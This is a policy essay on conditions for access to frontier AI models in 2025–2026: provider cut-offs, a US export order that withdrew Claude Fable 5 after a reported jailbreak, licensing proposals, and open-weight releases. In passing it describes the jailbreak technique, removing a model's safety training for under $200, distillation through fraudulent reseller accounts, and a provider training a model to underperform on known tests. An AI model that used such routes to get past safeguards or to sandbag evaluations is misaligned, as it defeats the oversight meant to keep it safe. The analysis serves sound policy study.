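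Nobody accused Windsurf of misuse. After the OpenAI deal collapsed in July, another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf, and Windsurf's users regained access to Claude. As with the rule on Chinese ownership, access depended on who owned the developer or was about to buy it, but Anthropic gave no security reason in this case.

Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to the Claude API around the beginning of August 2025. It told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. According to Wired, OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

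The distinction was sensible in principle. Later that month the two companies published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models earlier in the summer, so rivals can evidently grant access for a limited purpose. But evaluation is harder to separate from product development when the same engineers do both. If a test shows that Claude handles dangerous requests better, OpenAI also learns what to improve.

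Anthropic relied on a clause common among providers. Its commercial terms forbid customers from using the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". OpenAI's 2023 business terms were narrower. They banned using its models' output to develop competing AI models, but allowed customers to train a classifier for their own use, such as one that sorts support emails. Google's API terms contain a similar ban on competing models.

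Such a clause covers more companies as the provider enters more markets. Anthropic sells a coding tool, a security scanner and products for law firms and banks, so many of its customers sell something that competes with it. Read literally, the clause would let Anthropic cut off a coding start-up that had never trained a model. Anthropic does sell to such companies, so in practice they depend on its choosing not to enforce the clause. A ban limited to training general-purpose models on Claude's answers would cover distillation without affecting these customers.

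### What the five questions show

OpenAI and Anthropic both published their geographic rules. OpenAI gave its Chinese users about two weeks to move to other services after a long period of light enforcement, while Anthropic applied its ownership rule immediately. Anthropic's terms included no rule that customers such as Windsurf could lose access if a competitor planned to buy them.

Ownership is only loosely related to the stated risks. The rule treats a car maker, a games studio and an AI laboratory alike if each has a Chinese majority owner. It also misses a company with no Chinese shareholders that sells Claude's answers to a Chinese laboratory. Anthropic could exclude companies that develop large models or work for the military, and let other Chinese-owned businesses apply for access if their users are verified and their use is closely monitored. Anthropic's best objection is that a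 parent company could order a harmless subsidiary to hand over its access. Monitoring might detect this, but only after some damage.

Ownership is much easier for an outsider to check. Company registers and annual reports usually show who holds a majority, and two people reading them should reach the same answer. Owners can still hide, though. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax ran a service reselling American models through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. The clause against competing products is much harder to apply consistently, because Anthropic decides what competes with it.

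A provider's commercial interest matters most to the question of equal treatment. Anthropic's ownership rule excludes some of its strongest competitors, but also thousands of companies that pose no threat to its business, so it is not simply a device against rivals. Still, Anthropic gains whenever a rival loses access. If it were a dominant company, competition law would require it to justify such a refusal objectively. The security case would be more convincing if an outside body, rather than the provider, decided which companies were too dangerous to serve. The US government's later order against use by foreign nationals took that decision away from the company, but it drew the line by nationality, which is an even cruder test than ownership.

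Excluded developers at least know why they were refused, because the rule itself is the reason. An appeal could correct a mistake about who owns a company, but it could not help a harmless Chinese-owned company. Anthropic's announcement mentions no exemptions. Even a simple geographic rule needs a usable explanation. The developer with several API keys who received OpenAI's warning could not fix the problem without knowing which key had caused it.

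These rules exclude companies that comply with them, but the available evidence suggests that they have not kept determined laboratories out. Anthropic and the US agencies describe a grey market of resellers that give Chinese users access to American models, including one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

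Other conditions seem to have worked better. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Claude Fable, gave up because of that model's stronger safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model. Anthropic also saw no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which only vetted customers could use. Even so, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that Anthropic assessed Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, as rivalling Mythos in hacking ability. Safeguards on one model may therefore only delay a competitor that can learn from another model or make progress by itself.

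## The US government's control of model releases in 2026

Until June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decided for themselves which countries and companies to refuse. That month the US government began to make some of these decisions. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary government review of the most capable new models. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, and Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners.

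### The June 2 order

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design the review. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". A provider may ask whether a model it is developing is covered. If the model is covered, the provider may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the provider and the government choose together.

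The 30 days therefore come before the partners get the model, rather than before its public release. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick, notes that ordinary customers may wait longer because general release typically follows the partner phase. An earlier proposal would have given the government 90 days.

The order's two purposes for early access are secure innovation and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Giving early access to a start-up that sells accounting software would not obviously serve either purpose, and the order doesn't specify how to become a trusted partner.

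Under one clause, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The clause doesn't cancel the government's powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received the department's letter at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, three days after it had put Fable 5 on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no specific details. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running.

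On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. On June 30, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

| Period in 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | General sale | Approved partners | Not yet released |
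| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | Organisations on a government list | Small group of partners |
| July 1 to 8 | General sale | Approved partners | Small group of partners |
| After July 8 | General sale | Approved partners | Cleared for a broad launch |

### How export law can reach a hosted model

The Commerce Department controls exports of dual-use goods and technology through its Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau publishes lists of items that need an export licence, but it can also send a confidential letter telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. Under the regulations, this is an "is informed" requirement. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the June 12 letter took this form. The letter was not public until Bloomberg published it on June 16.

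A licence requirement applies only to exports. For users abroad, the letter covered sending or taking the models out of the United States. For foreigners inside the country, it relied on the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The rule would cover, for example, a German engineer working in Ohio on a temporary visa, but not a permanent resident.

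Neither rule seems to fit a hosted model. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) observes that the weights stay on servers in the United States, while access to the model's abilities crosses the border. A customer sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the bureau's 2016 rule did not count merely potential access to technology as a release, and that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. The deemed-export rule fits Anthropic's foreign employees better, at least those who work directly with the weights.

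According to the essay, the department will probably answer that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because a customer who asks enough questions can train a copy of the model. The essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. This comparison may understate the risk of distillation, which American agencies say Chinese laboratories already practise on an industrial scale. But very few of the foreign nationals covered by the letter were building rival models.

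Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has raised another possibility, treating individual answers as the export. An answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop an item that the regulations already cover. This would avoid the argument about release, since the provider plainly releases each answer to the user. However, the June 12 letter named the two models and did not specify any particular kind of answer.

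The department also cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. This was an odd choice, because the letter applied to nationals of every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. The department's second citation, to a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, is less specific and so easier to apply to such a broad order.

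On June 23 the company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a federal court in Washington. It argued, among other things, that the models' answers are informational material, which American law protects from some trade restrictions. The controls ended a week later, before the court ruled. Despite the legal doubts, the models were unavailable in the meantime because Anthropic had complied at once. A company that ignores an export order risks severe penalties if the order turns out to be lawful.

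### The security case

Officials acted after a researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. According to Reddie, Amazon's chief executive passed the information to the administration. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration feared misuse by military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

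The concern was reasonable in principle. Fable 5 was a Mythos-class model for general use, so its safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic otherwise gave only to approved partners. Anthropic itself thought that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak one day, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities.

Anthropic replied that nobody had found one yet. The US government, Britain's AI institute and private testers had helped it attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. Anthropic understood that the reported technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. It argued that no provider could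 release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

The government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, though it may have known more than it disclosed, and Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw. The jailbreak also doesn't explain the order against Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had already vetted. If the department feared that foreign intelligence services might steal or distil that model, it could have said so, and that reason would have applied whether or not Fable had a flaw.

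### What developers experienced

Developers had no notice of Fable 5's withdrawal in June 2026, whereas even Windsurf had almost five days' notice when Anthropic cut it off. A developer could send Fable 5 a request in the afternoon and find the model gone that evening. Anthropic could tell its customers only what it believed the government's reason was.

The interruption lasted 19 days. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few products can have depended on it alone, and developers could go back to an older Claude model. Those who had rewritten their software for Fable 5 would have had to test it again on another model, without knowing how long they would need that model. The same order against a model that had been on sale for a year would have done much more damage.

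American citizens lost access too, although the order did not apply to them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An identity check like OpenAI's would not have solved this, because it verifies one person per organisation, not the thousands of employees and customers who may use the model through that organisation. A start-up that makes a homework app, for example, would have to ask every pupil's nationality and pass the answer on, or at least act on it, to obey such an order without shutting everyone out.

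Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's guide, advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish AI users' nationality. A large bank can check its personnel files, but a small developer preparing for an order that may never come would have to start collecting sensitive information about its users, which could then be stolen.

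The department eased the restriction on June 26. Lutnick's letter allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it again. Reddie describes the recipients as major US firms and government agencies, and Sobhan as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. An American start-up not named in the annex had no more access than a French one. The government now based access on trust instead of nationality, but did not publish its criteria for deciding whom to trust.

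Customers abroad also worried because they had learned that the US government could switch off a model their products ran on without having to tell them why. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for the EU to build its own AI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the order and the directive as "the quiet relocation" of decisions about access from open politics to national security.

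### GPT-5.6 and the government's list

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the same day Lutnick allowed the partial return of Mythos 5. The company had already shown the government its plans and the model's abilities. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that at the government's request it was starting with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The announcement didn't name the partners, explain how OpenAI had chosen them or offer other developers a way to apply.

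Press reports suggest that OpenAI had to ask the government to approve its list of customers, not just share it. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer. In July Quartz (2026) called the result a "government-curated access list" and said it went beyond the review in the June order. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. On July 8, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

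OpenAI had its own reasons for caution. It wrote that it was releasing the model in phases partly because tests could not capture every way people might use it or combine it with other tools. It also wanted to use the preview to find out how often its safeguards blocked legitimate work. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch, so the government's request evidently made the first phase much narrower.

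By OpenAI's measure, GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. The government may have a lower threshold, but in June the agencies were still within the 60 days they had to develop the tests and set the threshold. They were therefore restricting a model before the deadline for deciding what counted as a covered frontier model.

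OpenAI accepted the restriction as the strongest path to a broader release within weeks, but said it didn't think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The objection is fair, though it applies equally to OpenAI's own programmes. Daybreak also keeps the most capable security models from most developers, and for longer than twelve days.

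### Why a voluntary framework can work as a licence

A company needs a licence when an authority can stop it from proceeding without permission. The June order requires no permission, but a provider that declines the review now knows that the Commerce Department can withdraw its model by letter on a Friday evening. The provider can reduce that risk by showing the government the model first and delaying the launch if officials ask.

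In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August article for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Adam Conner argues that no single step created a licensing system but that the steps together amount to one. The government punished one company with export controls, a second accepted a limited release two weeks later, and officials then cleared that company's general launch. Conner used the same description in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

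For Anthropic, cooperation that the order describes as voluntary became a condition of selling its models. According to Sobhan, Lutnick lifted the controls after the company agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick added that the department could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

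The evidence about OpenAI is less direct. OpenAI did not mention a threat in its announcement, and a company may delay a launch for a few weeks only to keep on good terms with the government. Fenwick notes that the government is also a significant customer for many providers. Conner argues that after June 12 nobody needed to make a threat. That is plausible, but no outsider can tell how much fear of export controls affected OpenAI's decision.

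The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open models, so it does not restrict the Chinese models that compete with hosted American models. In September, Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) announced that Protect Democracy, an American campaign group, was suing to enforce its request for information about the framework. The text was still secret in mid-October. Conner listed open questions including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to see it, and whether it prevents providers from sharing models with foreign governments.

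The last question affects safety as well as trade. Britain's AI institute helped test Fable 5 before its launch. If the framework delays or forbids such cooperation, providers may lose some testing that could find a jailbreak before the public does.

Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in October, in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, that the White House had also set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. By December the force had told providers of frontier models to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

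### Judging conditions that the government keeps secret

The government published the June order but almost nothing a developer would need to predict a decision. It has reason to keep its cyber tests classified, since a provider could train a model to do badly on known tests and an attacker might learn from them. These risks don't justify hiding the whole framework. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so a provider can at least tell whether its model faces review. The government could also publish what it expects of a trusted partner.

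The restriction on foreign nationals had little to do with the reported flaw, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak and a Canadian hospital's security team would have had no reason to. As far as Anthropic's account shows, the department did not first try a milder measure, such as giving the company a few days to fix the problem or asking it to block security work on Fable 5 for everyone. The government might have needed to act within hours if attackers were already using the technique, but Anthropic had heard of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result.

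A person's nationality is easy to check with a passport. If the list for Mythos 5 is public, outsiders can also see whether an organisation is on it. But they cannot check whether the listed organisations deserved their places more than those left off.

It is harder for the government to show that it would have treated another company the same way, because its reasons are secret. It gave Anthropic a binding order but made a request of OpenAI, although according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with an earlier Mythos model on one test of writing exploits. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though, according to Anthropic, it could find the flaws that had caused the alarm. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk. None of this proves that officials singled Anthropic out, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may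 have been legitimate.

Conner also describes a hypothetical case in which the government admits the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. A more ordinary danger is that officials choose large companies they already know, and smaller competitors get the model later. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's approach in June as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. Companies that can send staff to Washington have an advantage in such a system.

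Anthropic could negotiate and regained its models within three weeks, but developers that depended on those models had no part in the talks. The June order expressly creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer would need to base a claim on another law, as Legion Legaltech tried to do. A lawsuit is also slow compared with a 19-day interruption.

The government has published no evidence on whether the restrictions prevented any attack. The pause may have led to better safeguards, since Anthropic made its commitments during that time. With the flaw fixed, the administration could show this by describing what the jailbreak had made possible and what had changed.

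### Three proposals in Congress

Anthropic objected to the June directive partly on procedural grounds. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". By December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for such a process.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on July 23, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that this version already included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff proposed the MONITOR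 Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. They had announced an outline on November 19, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter, and give the government power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how they differ.

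| Proposal | Who would test the models | What a provider would need for release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards to meet, though the government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval of each advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Compliance with safety standards set by the government; the Commerce Secretary could still block a model |

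The MONITOR Act would, in effect, turn the administration's current practice into law. That could help developers even if it made approval compulsory, because providers would know when they needed permission and could warn customers of the delay. The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most control over standards. It would let CAISI, the centre that evaluated GPT-5.6, require providers to limit how fast their models' abilities grow. A standard written before a model exists is easier to apply consistently than a judgement about one company's product.

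Appeals get little attention. Hashim and colleagues mention no appeals process in their comparison of the proposals. Conner says any law that lets the government restrict a model should also require disclosure, give those affected access to the courts, and perhaps let Congress overturn the decision. These protections would matter most for emergency orders. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue such orders almost immediately, while most of its other measures would start only after 18 months.

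All three proposals, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, deal with whether a provider may release a model. A start-up left off a list of trusted partners has a different complaint, which is that the government has allowed the release but only to other companies. To help that start-up, Congress would also have to require published criteria for early access and let rejected applicants ask for a review.

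## Published weights and conditions that cannot be withdrawn

Anthropic could obey the Commerce Department's June order because Claude Fable 5 ran on servers that the company and its resellers controlled. A company that publishes a model's weights has to set its conditions before release, by limiting what the model can do or by attaching a licence that forbids some uses. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot chose to limit the model itself before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026.

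### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the late stage in which a developer teaches an existing model to carry out tasks. Moonshot did this largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. As Moonshot scaled up this training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data it used midway through training and to security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

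Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test built from recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing with the usual defences on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81% and the old K3 33.3%.

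Post-training had therefore added 57.2 percentage points, and the cuts removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth. Writing an exploit takes skills that any good programmer needs, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why it crashes. Moonshot kept the training that teaches those skills, so it is not surprising that most of the hacking ability remained.

The practical effect may be smaller still, because an attacker isn't limited to three attempts. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the released model would succeed about 42% of the time on each attempt ($1 - 0.19^{1/3}$). With five attempts it would solve about 94% of the tasks, more than the uncut version solved with three. Real tasks vary, and some may be beyond the released model however often it tries, so 94% is probably too high. But an attacker can make up at least part of the difference by making more attempts.

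Moonshot justified its decision by saying that it did not want open weights to advance the frontier of AI hacking capabilities, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. The cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above to below an open rival, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the released model on simulated corporate networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed about equally on three new networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones, though neither model completed the hardest one. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to approved partners in June. Five months later, anyone with enough hardware could download and run a model with similar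 ability, even after Moonshot's cuts.

Moonshot could also have trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but refusals are a weak condition once the weights are public. British and American government testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Removing refusals is also cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama model for under $200 of computing. Removing data should last longer, because an attacker has to supply knowledge that the model never learned, but how much longer is unclear. Moonshot could test this by retraining the released model on public security material and reporting the cost of recovering the 9.5 points.

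A condition built into the weights applies to everyone who uses the model. Moonshot rejects no applicants and needs no appeals process, and a two-person company gets the same model as a bank. A hospital's security team also gets the weakened version and has no vetted programme through which to request a more capable one. Moonshot argues that open access helps defenders, such as those checking old code that rarely gets a security review, but Maier's account includes no measurement of how much weakening the model hurts that work.

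### Licences that forbid uses

A licence costs a model's developer almost nothing and can be much more specific than removing material from the training data. Meta has published its Llama models since 2023 under terms that let most companies use them commercially for free. An attached policy forbids, among other things, creating malware, developing weapons, and military or espionage uses. The Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), a family of standard texts, work similarly. The version released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 bans using the model to harm minors, give medical advice, or make fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified copy has to pass on the bans too.

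*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) counted about 40,000 software and model repositories using these licences by the end of 2023. They are not open-source licences in the strict sense, because the Open Source Initiative's definition forbids discrimination against fields of use, as Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) points out. Moonshot also published K3 under a custom licence, which *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls restrictive.

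Some clauses are unrelated to safety. Under Meta's terms, a company needs a separate licence if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out, and Meta can refuse that licence at its sole discretion. The condition is published and easy to check, but it excludes a handful of Meta's largest rivals regardless of how dangerous their use would be. Meta also withheld some newer Llama models from companies based in the EU.

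A licensor can enforce these conditions only if it learns of a breach, and for that it depends on what users reveal about themselves. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. This came to light because the researchers had described it in an academic paper. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not take the files back. Days later Meta made an exception to its ban on military use for American defence agencies and their contractors.

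A licensor that identifies an offender can end the licence, demand that the user delete the model, and sue. It may have to sue abroad, and whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled. If copyright doesn't, the licensor has only a contract, which someone who got the files from a third party may never have accepted. The Stable Diffusion licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but this is of little use against a copy on an offline computer. Public examples of a model's maker suing over a forbidden use are hard to find.

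Evidence on compliance mostly concerns licence terms. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licences from published models into the software built on them. In 35.5% of cases where a model was built into software, the developers dropped restrictive clauses by choosing a more permissive licence. A company that adopts such software may never learn that the original terms banned what it plans to do. The study didn't measure how many people then used a model in a forbidden way, which would be far harder to observe.

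Licences probably influence established companies, whose lawyers read them and whose products are visible, but they do little to deter criminals, who are already breaking more serious laws.

### How far behind the open models are

Critics of API conditions argue that if anyone can download a capable model, identity checks and monitoring on hosted models only burden honest developers, because attackers will use the download. This is right only if the open model is about as good as the restricted one, attackers can run it, and getting it some months after the restricted one is almost as useful to them.

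Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay from the day a proprietary model on public sale first reached a given score on a general index to the day the weights of a model with the same score became public. On that measure, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks models can complete and put the usual lag at about 4.4 months. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that the gap had shrunk from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months.

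| What was compared | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General index, at release of the weights (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| The same index (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model | 175 days |
| Length of task completed (Mozilla) | Open models in general | About 4.4 months |
| Separate hacking tasks (AISI, July) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI, July) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
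| Simulated attacks on better-defended networks (AISI, December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The gap looks smallest on the general index. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against judging every generation by one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who put K3 four to six months behind in *On Kimi K3*, wrote that "the months are denser now", meaning that a month covers more progress than it used to.

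The open model is therefore about as good as a restricted model from the previous spring or summer, but worse than the current one, so conditions on access to the newest model still keep some capability from attackers.

### What it costs to run one

Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and K3.1 Pro is built on the same base. K3 is far too large for a laptop, but volunteers shrink such models by storing each number less precisely, which usually makes them somewhat less accurate. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores most of K3 at 2.5 bits per number, so the weights take up roughly 875 gigabytes ($2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 2.5 / 8$ bytes) and fit on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips.

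At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip, the server costs about $17,000 a month, which is a lot for a small company that needs the model all day. A criminal group that needs it for only one weekend would pay a little over $1,000.

Most people don't need their own server, because other companies host open models and charge by use. In AISI's July tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. A hosting company can impose its own identity checks and filters, but anyone who rents a server and installs the model themselves avoids them.

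For honest developers, the work of hosting a model seems to be a bigger obstacle than the price. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named infrastructure costs as a challenge with open models, 24% named maintenance and 23% named deployment complexity. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to a lack of tools.

### What a few months' delay is worth

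AISI uses "preparation time" to mean the period when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. In the best example, Project Glasswing, partners had access to a restricted Mythos model from April 2026, seven months before the weights of K3.1 Pro came out.

The value of the head start depends on how quickly flaws are repaired. Suppose defenders find 1,000 serious flaws, and an open model able to find the same ones is released five months later. If the owners have fixed 700 by then, attackers can exploit only the other 300. If they have fixed only 100, the restriction has achieved little beyond informing defenders of the flaws. Glasswing's results so far suggest that repairing flaws takes longer than finding them.

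Delaying a model's release helps less when there is no flaw to fix in the meantime. No software patch can protect pensioners from convincing fraudulent phone calls, so holding back a voice model for a few months mainly postpones the fraud. A delay of that length would also do little against biological misuse, because defences against it take longer to build.

Open weights therefore undermine some API conditions but do not make all of them pointless. Conditions on the newest models still delay access to similar capabilities, perhaps for longer than the gap suggests, since some of the laboratories that publish weights have allegedly learned from restricted models through distillation. Conditions on older models get harder to defend each month. One developer blocked by Claude's safeguards had already switched to GLM 5.3.

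A provider could review its conditions whenever an open model catches up. If K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5 at attacking networks, Anthropic has less reason to keep an independent researcher away from Mythos 5's exploit-writing abilities. Anthropic could answer that three simulated networks are a small sample, or that a hosted model is still easier for an unskilled attacker to use. Both answers are reasonable, but they support milder conditions than the ones Anthropic set when nobody could download an equivalent model.

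### Private data and a model nobody can withdraw

Many developers choose open weights mainly for privacy, not to avoid safety checks. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines sends no patient data to a provider, so the objections to 30-day retention don't apply. Anthropic's worry that Chinese law can compel a company to share data would apply to prompts sent to Moonshot's API, but not to prompts sent to a copy of Moonshot's model on a server in Lyon. The hospital still has to protect the server and comply with the GDPR itself. A developer that rents an open model from a hosting company still sends its data to that company.

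Another benefit AISI lists is that providers cannot change or retire a published model. Developers who lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days in June would have kept working if they had held the weights. Publishing weights also helps small providers. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it lacked computing capacity. Publishing the weights let others supply that capacity.

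Open models also reach people whom providers have little commercial reason to serve. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in northern New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a small model that runs on the phone without a signal. Neither project needs a model that can break into a network, so a rule could target the most capable models without affecting either one.

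The same independence protects careless developers. When FoloToy's teddy bear discussed sex with testers, OpenAI could cut the company off. If FoloToy had run an open model on its own servers, a consumer group would have had to persuade the toy maker, the shops or a regulator to act.

### China's draft export controls

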